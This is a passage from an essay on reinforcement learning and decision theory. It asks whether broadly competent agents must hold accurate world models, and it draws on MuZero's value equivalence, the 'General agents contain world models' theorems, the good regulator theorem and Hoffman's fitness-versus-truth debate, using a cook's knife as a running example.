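where π is the agent's own policy, v_π its true value function, and T̃_π the model's Bellman operator, applied K times. If the model is properly value equivalent for π, the updates leave the true values unchanged and the error is zero.

The proof splits this error into three parts. The network's value function v may be wrong to begin with, the model may lead to a hidden state with the wrong value after K steps, or it may predict the wrong rewards on the way. The loss penalises all three. For the first part, MuZero cannot compare v with v_π, which it doesn't know, but it can check whether v stays the same when updated with n steps of real experience. If those updates barely change v, then v must be close to v_π. Putting the three parts together gives

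(error in proper value equivalence)² ≤ C × (average loss)

for some constant C. So if the loss falls to zero, the model is properly value equivalent for π, at least in the states that π visits.

One of the assumptions behind C is that the largest error of v in any state is at most g times its typical error in the states the agent visits. Grimm and colleagues call this assumption modest, but g may have to be very large if the agent hardly ever visits some states, and the bound then guarantees very little. The loss also can't reach zero in an environment with real randomness. In the earlier gamble, even the correct prediction of 5 has a squared error of 25 every time.

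More seriously, the result covers only one policy, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires the model to be right about every deterministic policy. Suppose the cook always sharpens a blunt knife, and her model learns only from her own records. She uses the knife two weeks in a row only when it has stayed sharp, so the second reward in those records is always 10. The model therefore predicts 10 and 10 for "use it, then use it again". If she committed to that plan without looking at the knife, the second reward would average only 5.5. The model still gives her usual policy its correct value of 16, but if she used it to search two weeks ahead for a better plan, she would value the sharp knife at 18.

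In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues compared MuZero with four earlier agents that learn models in a similar way. They classed it as the only one that covers both many policies and many functions, and they thought this might explain its stronger performance. By 2021, however, they described its loss as covering a single policy, and they tried to improve on it. While MuZero trained, they stored up to 128 past versions of the parts of its network that give the policy and the value function. They then added a loss that trained the model to predict the values of these past policies too, correcting for the actions having come from the current policy.

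They ran both versions on all 57 Atari games for 500 million frames, compared with 20 billion in the original work. The version with past policies had a higher average score in 32 games, a lower one in 21, and the same one in four. In the submarine game Seaquest the score rose from 27,530 to 141,725, but in Robotank it fell from 53 to 25. The improvement over all games was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044, with three runs per game). Covering more policies therefore seems to help, as the theory predicts, but 128 snapshots of one agent are far from covering all policies.

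The smaller experiments in the two papers had much better coverage. In the 2020 tests against maximum likelihood, the models learned from a million transitions collected by choosing actions uniformly at random. The ball-catching game had only 250 states, and the four-rooms environment had 68. Value equivalence did better than maximum likelihood whether the models had to be right about the true value functions of randomly generated policies or about functions the agent could represent.

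In 2021 Grimm and colleagues trained models of the larger four-room grid on 100,000 policies at a time, with exact values for each. When they limited the models' capacity, models trained to be accurate only for deterministic policies led to better plans than models trained to be accurate for random ones too, and the advantage grew as the limit tightened. In all these experiments the agent got information about actions that no sensible policy would take, whereas MuZero learns mostly from actions it rated highly.

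### How accurate the trained models are

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested the trained models directly. He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) for 100,000 steps, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) for a million, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000, and saved copies of each agent along the way. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable, the setting MuZero was designed for.

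A model's value prediction error can be measured without knowing what its hidden states mean. Researchers start from a real state, choose a sequence of actions, and add up the discounted rewards from the environment. They then run the same actions through the model and add up the rewards it predicts. The error is the difference between the two sums.

"What model does MuZero learn?" first tests the learned models on the agent's own policy, for which they had the most data. The error in predicted value was close to zero over one or two steps but grew steadily with more steps, even within the number of steps used in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the one policy that the theory covers.

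Next, they ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern held throughout training in all three environments and seemed to become clearer over time, possibly because the agent's choices became less random.

Many unlikely action sequences are bad, and an agent loses little by being wrong about them. Jinke He and colleagues therefore also tested each model on policies that the same agent followed earlier or later in training. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. More search won't help an agent find a better policy if it can't tell that the policy is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout,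 possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

The last experiment tested whether the models were good enough for planning. He and colleagues ran the tree search with the learned model and with the true environment, each with either MuZero's policy prior or a uniform prior that treats all actions alike. They also replaced the value network, which normally evaluates the positions at the ends of the tree, with random play inside the model, so that a good value network couldn't make up for a bad model.

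| | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some degree, but far worse than with the true environment | better than the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | better than the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Breakout | fails completely | no better than the prior alone |

The policy prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search mostly on familiar actions. Without it, the search tries actions the model is wrong about, and may choose them because of those errors. He et al. confirmed this in Cart Pole, where the model's errors were smaller on action sequences searched under the policy prior than on those searched under the uniform prior.

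These tests demand more of the model than ordinary play does. With its value network in place, MuZero did substantially better when it searched than when it followed the prior alone. The three environments are also small compared with Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a fully trained MuZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still played as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect model. In Atari games the benefit of further search levelled off at around 100 simulations. But the search in Go also used the policy prior, so the result shows that the model is good enough for moves that a strong player would consider. We can't infer from it how accurate the model is for other moves.

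Earlier studies had suggested that MuZero's success depends less on an accurate model than one might expect. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, altered or removed parts of MuZero's planning to see what each contributed. Search helped most during training, because it gave the policy better targets and led the agent to more informative experience. Simple, shallow planning often did as well as deep planning. In situations the agents had not trained on, searching before each move helped only slightly, and only if the model was highly accurate.

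de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the hidden states themselves. After an action, one can compare the hidden state that the dynamics function predicts with the one that the representation function produces from the real next observation. They found that the two can drift apart over a sequence of actions, and warned that this could make planning unstable. A drift of this kind need not affect the values, since two different hidden states can have the same value. The errors that He and colleagues measured are errors about reward, so they can't be harmless in that way.

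In theory, value equivalence lets an agent's model be wrong about anything that doesn't affect value. MuZero's model is also wrong about things that do affect value when they are far from what the agent usually does. Designers train the model to predict values accurately in general, but it does so only near the data that the agent's own policy collects. The agent can still perform extremely well because its policy prior keeps the search close to that data.

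An agent corrects some of these errors by acting on them. If its model overrates an action, the agent will probably try it and learn the truth, but it has no reason to try an action that the model underrates. The cook who wrongly thinks that the grinder returns knives blunt never sends him one, so she never finds out. MuZero chooses partly at random, so it has some chance of discovering such mistakes, but that chance shrinks as its policy becomes more settled. An agent that gets better at a task may therefore have fewer opportunities to correct its false beliefs about the actions it doesn't choose.

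### Models that allow for chance

MuZero uses a deterministic model, so it does not represent chance. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies stochastic models, which give probabilities to several next states and draw one. It finds that the usual losses favour models that vary less than the real environment.

The reason is that agents learn from single samples. A loss that compares the expected value in the model with the expected value in the environment gives the true model and the model that always predicts B the same score. But an agent that tries the gamble once sees a single ending, s′, and compares it with a single ending ŝ drawn from its model. Averaged over the model's draws, the squared difference is

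average of [v(ŝ) − v(s′)]² = [average v(ŝ) − v(s′)]² + variance of v(ŝ)

The first term on the right is the loss the designer intended. The second is the variance of the model's predictions, which a model can reduce by predicting less variation than it should. For the gamble with payoffs 0, 5 and 10, the average losses are as follows.

| Probabilities of A, B, C in the model | Expected value | Variance | Usual loss | Corrected loss |
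|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½, 0, ½ (the truth) | 5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| ¼, ½, ¼ | 5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.61, 0, 0.39 | 3.9 | 23.8 | 50 | 26.2 |

The usual loss gives the best score to the model that always predicts B. It gives the true model the same score as the model in the last row, which gets the expected value wrong. So in this case training favours a false model over the true one, even though the agent has enough capacity to represent the true one.

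Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the variance. An agent usually cannot repeat a real situation to see what else might have happened, but it can draw from its model as often as it likes, and two draws are enough to estimate the variance. The corrected loss gives the model in the last row a worse score. It again treats all models with the right expected value as equally good, which removes the preference for false models without creating one for the true model.

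The correction does not solve a second problem, which arises because MuZero trains its value function with the same loss as its model. Even a perfect model of the gamble will often draw A when the real outcome is C, and the loss then pushes the value of A towards 10. Since the draw and the real outcome are independent, A and C both end up with a value of 5. Their average is right, but the values no longer distinguish the good outcome from the bad one. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with an ordinary loss on real states.

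They tested these ideas by predicting the values of a fixed policy in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments. When the environment was nearly deterministic, the correction made no difference to a loss that trains only the model. As the environment became more random, the corrected version had the lowest error. The MuZero-style loss, which also trains the value function, did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models started out very uncertain and this uncertainty caused the bias.

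The next experiments used seven difficult simulated tasks, three with a humanoid body and four with a dog. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but had less effect on the dog tasks. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. Adding randomness makes a model less faithful to such a simulator in one respect, but it can also make the model's mistakes harder for the agent to exploit. Deterministic models did best on the humanoid tasks.

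Voelcker and colleagues also proved that a deterministic model can be enough even when the environment is random. If the possible states form a connected whole and values change smoothly from one to the next, some state has a value equal to the expected value of the next state, and the model can predict that one. In the gamble this state is B, which never occurs. The proof covers only one-step planning, and it doesn't show that training will find such a model. Still, an agent that uses a deterministic model, as is common, doesn't necessarily lose any accuracy about value, although its model can't represent chance correctly.

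### What later agents add

Many later agents add other losses to those for predicting reward and value. Voelcker and colleagues list three prominent lines of such work: EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from less experience; TD-MPC, which adapts MuZero's approach to continuous movements such as those of a robot's joints; and Dreamer, which trains its policy on experience that its model generates.

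One common addition is a consistency loss. It trains the model so that its predicted hidden state matches the agent's encoding of the real next observation:

‖predicted hidden state − encoding of the real next observation‖²

A latent consistency loss, used in EfficientZero and TD-MPC, penalises the drift that de Vries and colleagues observed. The other main option is a reconstruction loss, which trains the model to predict the observation itself, such as the next screen image. Dreamer is the best-known example. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes versions of MuZero with both losses. Adding reconstruction lets MuZero predict future observations without any qualitative change in how it plans.

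Designers add these losses because they help the agent earn more reward. Yue and colleagues' point that early value estimates are unreliable applies here too, and in some environments rewards are so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from besides these losses. In Voelcker and colleagues' experiments, agents could train stably with only a value-based loss, but they achieved almost nothing on the humanoid tasks until a consistency loss was added. He and colleagues suggest that richer losses may also help a model generalise when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

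A reconstruction loss can require a model to represent more of the world than a consistency loss does. The colour of the lamp beside the gamble, for example, has no effect on the payment. A consistency loss compares the model's prediction only with the agent's own encoding, so if the encoding leaves out the lamp, the model can be perfectly consistent without representing it. A reconstruction loss compares the prediction with what the agent sees, so the model has to keep track of the lamp if it is in view. Neither loss requires the agent to learn facts that make no difference to its observations.

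Predicting the next state can also conflict with predicting value. Suppose an agent has a deterministic model and encodes the endings A, B and C as the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The gamble leads to A or C with equal probability, so the consistency loss is lowest if the model predicts 1, the encoding of B. As before, that gives the right value if the payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, but not if they are 0, 0 and 10. Voelcker and colleagues show that the two losses agree in general only if value is a linear function of the encoding, plus a constant. The conflict disappears if the environment is deterministic, because the model can then predict the actual next state.

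So the theory of value equivalence describes the original MuZero much better than it describes agents with these extra losses. An agent trained to reconstruct its observations has to learn things that don't affect its rewards, so its model will probably contain more truths than its goal requires. The extra losses let the agent learn more from each transition it has collected, and may help it to generalise, but they provide no direct evidence about actions it has never tried.

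Work on world models has also moved towards agents meant to do many things. Zhu describes growing interest in models that learn from robots' recorded experience and from video, including video that shows scenes changing but not the actions that caused the changes. The aim is to learn about objects and the effects of actions in a way that an agent can reuse in a different kitchen, or for a different job in the same one. A model fitted to a single reward is of limited use for this because the designer does not know in advance which facts will matter for the next task.

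## When a wide range of goals forces an accurate model

The cook in the earlier example could be completely wrong about how quickly her knife goes blunt and still follow the best plan, because her only goal didn't depend on it. Now suppose her employer gives her a different goal every month. Sooner or later one of those goals will depend on how long the knife stays sharp, and the same mistake will make her fail.

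Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals has an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one. They were arguing mainly against the hope, which goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that an agent can be intelligent by reacting to the world without representing it. But their theorem is also the best support available for the first two steps of the convergence argument, which are that high capability requires accurate beliefs and that this accuracy extends to every matter of fact.

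### Finding out what the cook knows

In this theorem, the agent receives a goal instead of rewards. The goal might be to reach a certain state next or eventually, or to reach several states in order, and the agent either achieves it or fails. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

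Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that an agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random.

Suppose the cook buys a better knife, which goes blunt with probability 0.3 in each week of use. We want to find out whether she knows this, but we can only watch what she does. So we give her a goal with two alternatives:

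- Use the knife this week. After that, of the next ten times she uses a sharp knife, it must go blunt at most k times.
- Send the knife away this week. After that, of the next ten times she uses a sharp knife, it must go blunt more than k times.

Her first action commits her to one alternative, and after that she has nothing left to decide. She uses the knife when it is sharp, sends it away when it is blunt, and takes as long as she needs. So she should start with whichever alternative is more likely to succeed, and that depends on k.

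| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | send it away |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | send it away |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | send it away |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | use it |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | use it |

If we ask her about each k in turn, she first bets on "at most k" when k is 3, so she takes the probability to be roughly 3 out of 10, or 0.3. One version of the published procedure subtracts a half from k first, which gives 0.25, but the difference disappears with many trials. We get this estimate without asking her for the probability or looking inside her head. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a full table of transition probabilities.

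Ten trials don't determine the number very precisely, since a cook who believed anything from about 0.26 to 0.35 would switch at the same point. More trials narrow the range. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the depth of the goals. Ten trials correspond to a depth of 21, because each trial takes two subgoals and the first action adds one more. For p = 0.3 and an agent that never does worse than the best possible, the error is at most 0.22 at depth 10, 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.065 at depth 101.

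A less competent cook may choose the worse bet when the odds are close. With a failure rate of ½, she might switch at 2, 3 or 4, so our estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. But longer goals make up for this imprecision. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on goals up to depth 1,001, its model must still be accurate to within 0.065. Each new value of k also rules out some false models, as each new payoff did for the gamble with endings A, B and C.

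The goals in the proof make the agent do things that no sensible plan would include, such as repeatedly using one knife in one condition to see how often it goes blunt. MuZero was inaccurate about moves it rarely made, but it didn't need to be accurate about them because it only had to win, never to achieve something through bad moves. An agent that satisfies the theorem must be accurate even about actions it would otherwise rarely take, because some of its goals depend on them.

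### Why goals about the next moment reveal nothing

Now suppose all the cook's goals are about next week. If she has a sharp knife and needs a sharp one next week, she should send it away. If she needs a blunt one, she should use it. Both choices are right whatever the probability of blunting is, so we can't infer that probability from them.

Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent can be optimal for every goal about the very next state while its choices leave each transition probability free to be anything from 0 to 1. The choices show which action is more likely to lead to a given state, but not how likely each action is to do so.

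This is consistent with the results on value equivalence, in which enough functions forced the model to be true after a single update. A successful agent only has to make the right choices, which is a weaker requirement than giving the right values, as a value-equivalent model must. In the long goals with alternatives, though, each k sets a different threshold, and an agent can choose correctly at all of them only if it has the probability roughly right.

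### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then gave them goals of depth 10 to 600. These goals were simpler than the ones in the proof, because the agent only had to choose between a run of one outcome and a run of its opposite.

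With 500 steps of training and goals of depth 10, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.171 on average. With 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200, the average error fell to 0.031. Deeper goals didn't reduce it further, so most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents hadn't learned.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them satisfied the assumptions of the theorem. The procedure worked anyway, because the agents did well on average. This is encouraging, since no real agent will meet a standard for every goal. But the experiment doesn't test whether broad competence makes agents acquire a model, because these agents planned with an explicit model from the start, and the procedure recovered it from their choices.

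### Random choices, hidden states and fewer goals

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to choose at random. The failure rate then has to be below ½, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also weaker, at about 0.11 instead of 0.065 for the cook's knife and 50 trials (depth 101).

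Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough. "At most 3 out of 10" covers 176 different sequences of blunt and sharp, and an agent has to handle all of them as a single goal, whereas Cifuentes uses only two sequences at a time. For example, the cook can bet either that the knife will go blunt the next time she uses it or that it will stay sharp four times in a row. The chances are 0.3 and 0.24, so she bets on blunt. If it has to stay sharp only three times, the chances are 0.3 and 0.34, so she bets on sharp. These two choices show that she takes the probability of the knife going blunt to be between 0.276 and 0.318, a narrower range than the one from the ten trials. So an agent doesn't need to be good at an astronomical number of goals for its choices to reveal an accurate model.

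Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds if the agent can't see what state it is in, even if all states look the same to it. This is possible because the goals are still about the real states, so an agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until the right things have happened, which can take any amount of time because there is no deadline. If the goals were instead about what the agent observes, and everything looked the same, it could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions.

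Which kind of goal is more realistic depends on the case. A doctor, for example, wants patients to be cured, not just to look cured. But an agent can become good at achieving goals about hidden states only if whatever trains or selects it is somehow sensitive to those states.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement to do well at every goal with a requirement to do well on average. In the cook's bet for k = 2, the chances are 0.38 and 0.62. If she always chose wrongly, her chance of success would be about 38 per cent lower than the best possible, so if it is only 3.8 per cent lower, she is choosing wrongly about a tenth of the time. Average performance therefore limits how often an agent can choose the wrong side of a bet, provided the bets are not too close to even. Nayebi applies the same reasoning to memory under partial observation. If two histories lead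 to clearly different predictions, and the agent's tasks depend on the difference, the agent must remember something that distinguishes them.

Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can "force an agent to distinguish internal states that are never tested by the goals". *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that makes the same limit explicit. An affordance is an action that reliably does what it is meant to do in a given state, such as a robot picking up a block that is within reach and has nothing on top of it. If an agent is good at tasks made up of such actions, its choices contain an accurate model of those actions, but the proof does not cover other actions.

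A partial model can also be more useful than a full one. A planner choosing among ten actions at each of five steps has 100,000 sequences to consider, but only 243 if just three actions at each step are worth considering. Khetarpal and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A large language model predicted the result of each action, and in the partial version it first picked out the actions that were possible. With three blocks and a limit of four simulated searches, the planner with the full model never found a reward, while the one with the partial model found it after 2.75 searches on average and finished the task in five steps. The partial model also did better with five and seven blocks, although each comparison rests on only four runs.

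Both versions used the same language model and queried it about equally often, so the gain came from searching only among the actions the model had identified as possible. But a planner that never considers a necessary action will never succeed, so Khetarpal and colleagues recommend giving the excluded actions a small probability. For the convergence argument, the result means that agents with a limited range of tasks can have a reason to leave some things out of the models they plan with, besides the effort of learning them.

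### One goal in a changing environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved an earlier theorem in which the environment varies instead of the goal. The agent has one fixed utility function and must make good decisions after any of a large set of changes to its surroundings. It knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions.

Suppose an agent has to guess each day whether a pump is running, and the pump runs on 30 per cent of days. We tell the agent that with probability q an engineer will switch the pump on today, and will otherwise leave it alone. The chance that the pump is running is then q + (1 − q) × 0.3, which reaches ½ when q is about 0.286. An agent that always makes the better guess must switch from "off" to "on" at that point, so we can calculate the 0.3 from the value of q at which it switches. Richens and Everitt use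 many mixtures of such changes to recover a whole network of causes and effects, including variables that the agent never observes. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered network is approximate and may lack some weak connections.

The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses and predictions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the proof to sequences of decisions that do.

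Coping with a changing environment requires more knowledge than achieving many goals in a stable one. Suppose a barometer's needle always moves with the air pressure. In a stable environment, an agent can achieve any goal about the two by knowing that they move together. But if someone glues the needle down, the agent has to know that the pressure moves the needle and not the other way round. Richens and colleagues point out that their 2025 theorem doesn't guarantee this kind of knowledge, whereas their 2024 theorem does.

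The 2024 theorem guarantees less in another respect, because it recovers only the variables that influence the agent's utility, directly or through other variables. Even then, if a variable changes how widely some quantity varies but not its average, and the agent cares only about the average, its decisions carry no information about that variable. So the theorem implies that an agent with one goal that can cope with any change must know the causes of what it cares about, but not that it must know anything else.

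### The good regulator theorem and its repair

People made claims of this kind long before reinforcement learning. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, which keep some outcome steady despite disturbances. A cow, for example, keeps its blood at a constant temperature. They measured success by entropy, which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same, and concluded that the brain must model its environment to regulate efficiently.

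Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than that. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcome steadier by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. So the best regulator's responses to a given state all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator always gives the same response to the same state. They call this regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states.

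By that standard, the rule "use the knife when it is sharp and send it away when it is blunt" is a model of the knife, although it contains no information about how use or grinding changes it. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would also count as a model. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the proof assumes the regulator can already see the state of the system, so it doesn't have to infer anything. The theorem also doesn't apply to every good regulator, although the title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims it does. They allow that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

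Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory. The regulator first receives some evidence about the system's state and decides how much of it to store. Later it learns which decision it faces, and has to make the best choice using only what it stored.

For example, the evidence might make it either 30 or 40 per cent likely that a box contains a prize. If the agent is only ever offered an even bet on the box, it should refuse in both cases, so it doesn't need to remember which probability it was. If it might also be offered a bet that wins 65 if the prize is there and loses 35 if it isn't, it should take that bet only when the probability is above 35 per cent, so it has to remember whether it was. If bets with every possible threshold might come up, it has to remember the probability itself.

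Wentworth proves that this holds in general when the later decisions are varied enough that any two different states of knowledge about the system lead to different choices on at least one of them. If the agent also keeps no more information than it needs, its memory contains exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports, in some encoding.

Given the last condition, an agent that faces a wide range of later decisions must keep all the information that bears on any of them, and an agent that uses no more memory than it needs will forget the rest. If the evidence also revealed the colour of the box, and no bet depended on colour, the ideal regulator would not keep that information.

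### Does fitness beat truth?

Psychologists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about perception. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds that natural selection favours senses that track what is useful and hide what is real. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues compare two strategies. An organism with the "truth" strategy infers the most likely state of the world from what it senses, then acts on how useful that state would be. An organism with the "fitness" strategy estimates the expected usefulness directly from what it senses. Prakash and colleagues prove that if the way usefulness depends on the world is drawn at random, the fitness strategy almost always wins when there are many possible percepts.

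For example, an animal needs a moderate amount of water, since too little leaves it thirsty and too much drowns it. If it can have only two percepts, "less" and "more" are a poor choice, because each covers both good and bad amounts. An animal that perceives "the right amount" and "the wrong amount" will do better, though it can't tell too little water from too much.

The "truth" strategy in this proof is at a disadvantage because it acts on the single most likely state and ignores the others, a limitation that has little to do with truth. An organism that kept accurate probabilities for all the states could calculate expected usefulness from them and would do exactly as well as the fitness strategy. The comparison resembles the earlier gamble, where an agent that could store only one ending did better storing B, which never happens, than A or C.

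The best replies to Hoffman's argument concern the number of goals. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Manolo Martínez argues that it works only for organisms that respond to a single cue, whereas most animals combine information from several sources. For example, how useful a pool of water is depends on how thirsty the animal is, which it senses from its own body. An animal that saw the pool only as "useful" or "useless" couldn't combine what it saw with its thirst, so it needs to know how much water there is.

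Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Someone might want a stick as firewood one day and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same both times. If perception doesn't change with the goal, it has to serve every goal. In their evolutionary simulations, the fittest perceptual systems represented the world more accurately as the number of independent goals rose.

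Hoffman's theorem and these replies are compatible, and so are the theory of value equivalence and the theorems of Richens and colleagues. With one fixed set of payoffs, a representation only has to preserve what matters for those payoffs and can be false in every other respect. Fewer false representations work as more payoffs are added. The accuracy a successful agent needs therefore depends on the range of goals it can achieve. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense of skill at means-ends reasoning, does not by itself determine that range.

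### Can one final goal supply the range?

In most of these results the goals come from outside, but the agents that worry people usually have one final goal, such as making paperclips. A defender of convergence can reply that a large goal breaks into many smaller ones. To make paperclips on a large scale, an agent has to obtain steel, generate power, keep machines running and predict what its competitors will do. It will face so many different subgoals that it needs to know about nearly everything.

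One goal in a varied environment can have the same effect as several goals. The gamble described earlier leads to A or C with equal probability. Suppose A is always worth 0 and C is always worth 10, while B is worth 5 if the agent has a certain key and nothing if it doesn't. The agent's final goal never changes, but it faces both sets of payoffs at different times. A model in which the gamble always leads to B gives the right value when the agent has the key and the wrong one when it doesn't.

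But this works only if the agent uses the same piece of knowledge in both situations. It might instead store one entry for the gamble with the key and another for the gamble without it. "Always B" is then good enough for the first. For the second, the agent can use any entry that gives C a probability of ½, including one in which the gamble leads to B the rest of the time. With that choice, both entries are false, but the agent never makes a mistake. Separate entries become impractical in a large environment, because there are too many situations to store one for each, and what an agent learns in one situation helps in a new one only if the two have something in common. So pressure to generalise is an important part of the case for accuracy, alongside the number of subgoals.

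Subgoals also differ from the goals in the theorem because the agent chooses them, so it can avoid relying on things it doesn't understand. If the paperclip maker knows a lot about steel and little about aluminium, it can plan to use steel, and may never find out what it was missing. Competition would reduce this freedom, since a rival that understood aluminium could force it to learn about aluminium too.

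Finally, subgoals matter only because of the final goal. Richens and Everitt's theorem describes the limiting case, in which an agent that has a single utility function and copes with every change has to know whatever influences that utility. If the goal is to turn a planet into paperclips, the relevant causes include most of physics and chemistry and a good deal of human psychology. That is far more than the cook's two-state table contains, and it makes the first step of the convergence argument very plausible for such an agent. But the agent can still ignore anything that doesn't affect the number of paperclips. Whether moral facts affect that number is a separate question.

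### Learning a fact when it is needed

Even when a fact might matter, an agent doesn't always have to know it in advance. Richens and Everitt distinguish between adapting to new conditions with existing knowledge and adapting by retraining in them, and their theorem covers only the first. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions and see who recovers, and so has to understand the treatment's effects beforehand.

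If the cook's goal let her test the knife for a few years before betting, she could start out knowing nothing about how fast it goes blunt and still bet almost perfectly. She needs the knowledge in advance only because the goal makes her bet with her first action. So the theorems apply most clearly when an agent has to commit itself before it can investigate. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals in nature were often in this situation, because a failed attempt could be fatal.

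How much an agent should learn in advance depends on how likely a fact is to matter and how hard it will be to find out later. If a fact has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering, and looking it up when needed would take 5 units of effort, then already knowing it saves at most 0.005 units on average. Many facts are worth less than the memory they take up. Others are worth learning early because they will be unavailable later, as in Wentworth's setting, where the evidence arrives only once.

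An agent that relies on learning later must instead know how to find things out and notice when it doesn't know enough. The cook who wrongly believed that the grinder returned knives blunt never thought she had anything to learn from him. A capable agent that learns on demand must therefore be accurate about the limits of its own knowledge, which is demanding. But this supports a weaker conclusion than the second step of the convergence argument, because such an agent could find out almost anything that came to matter to it and would have no reason to look into the rest.

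### Facts that broad competence does not require

The theorem bounds the absolute error in a probability, so it constrains estimates of rare events only weakly. Suppose the cook's knife also has one chance in a thousand of snapping each time she uses it, and she can replace it if it does. It has a 95 per cent chance of surviving 50 uses, so she will bet on "it never snaps", just as she would if she thought it couldn't. At that depth, the bound allows an error of 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. She doesn't need to know that the knife can snap until the goals involve at least 693 uses, when it becomes more likely than not to snap. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with any limit on its depth, or any tolerance for failure, can ignore some transitions in this way.

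The theorems also assume a fixed list of states. If the states of the knife are "sharp" and "blunt", an agent that can achieve every goal has to know how often one turns into the other, but it doesn't need to know anything about steel or why edges wear down. One can always choose a more detailed list, but the theorems then apply only if the agent can also achieve goals about the extra details. The mathematics doesn't single out any list as the complete description of the world. The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also excludes permanent changes, such as a death or an extinction.

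Nayebi proves that even a perfect table of transitions doesn't in general settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose the cook sent her knife away last week. She may know that it would have gone blunt with probability 0.3 if she had used it, but no goal about future weeks requires her to know whether it would have gone blunt that time.

Richens and colleagues prove that the information is present in the agent's policy, but they are careful not to claim that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. In principle, a huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) go further in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* and treat models as something an observer attributes to a system. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator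 as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently, but the beliefs may be trivial.

Earlier it seemed fair to say that an agent believes the gamble leads to B if it acts accordingly when the payoffs change. By the same standard, a cook who bets correctly for every k believes that the knife goes blunt about 30 per cent of the time, however she arrives at her bets. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant of their procedure that comes closer to belief in the ordinary sense. It assumes only that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, and we can then recover that model with the same questions, whether it is true or false. The recovered model is true in the original theorem because the theorem also assumes that the agent actually succeeds.

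## Whether any goal requires accurate moral beliefs

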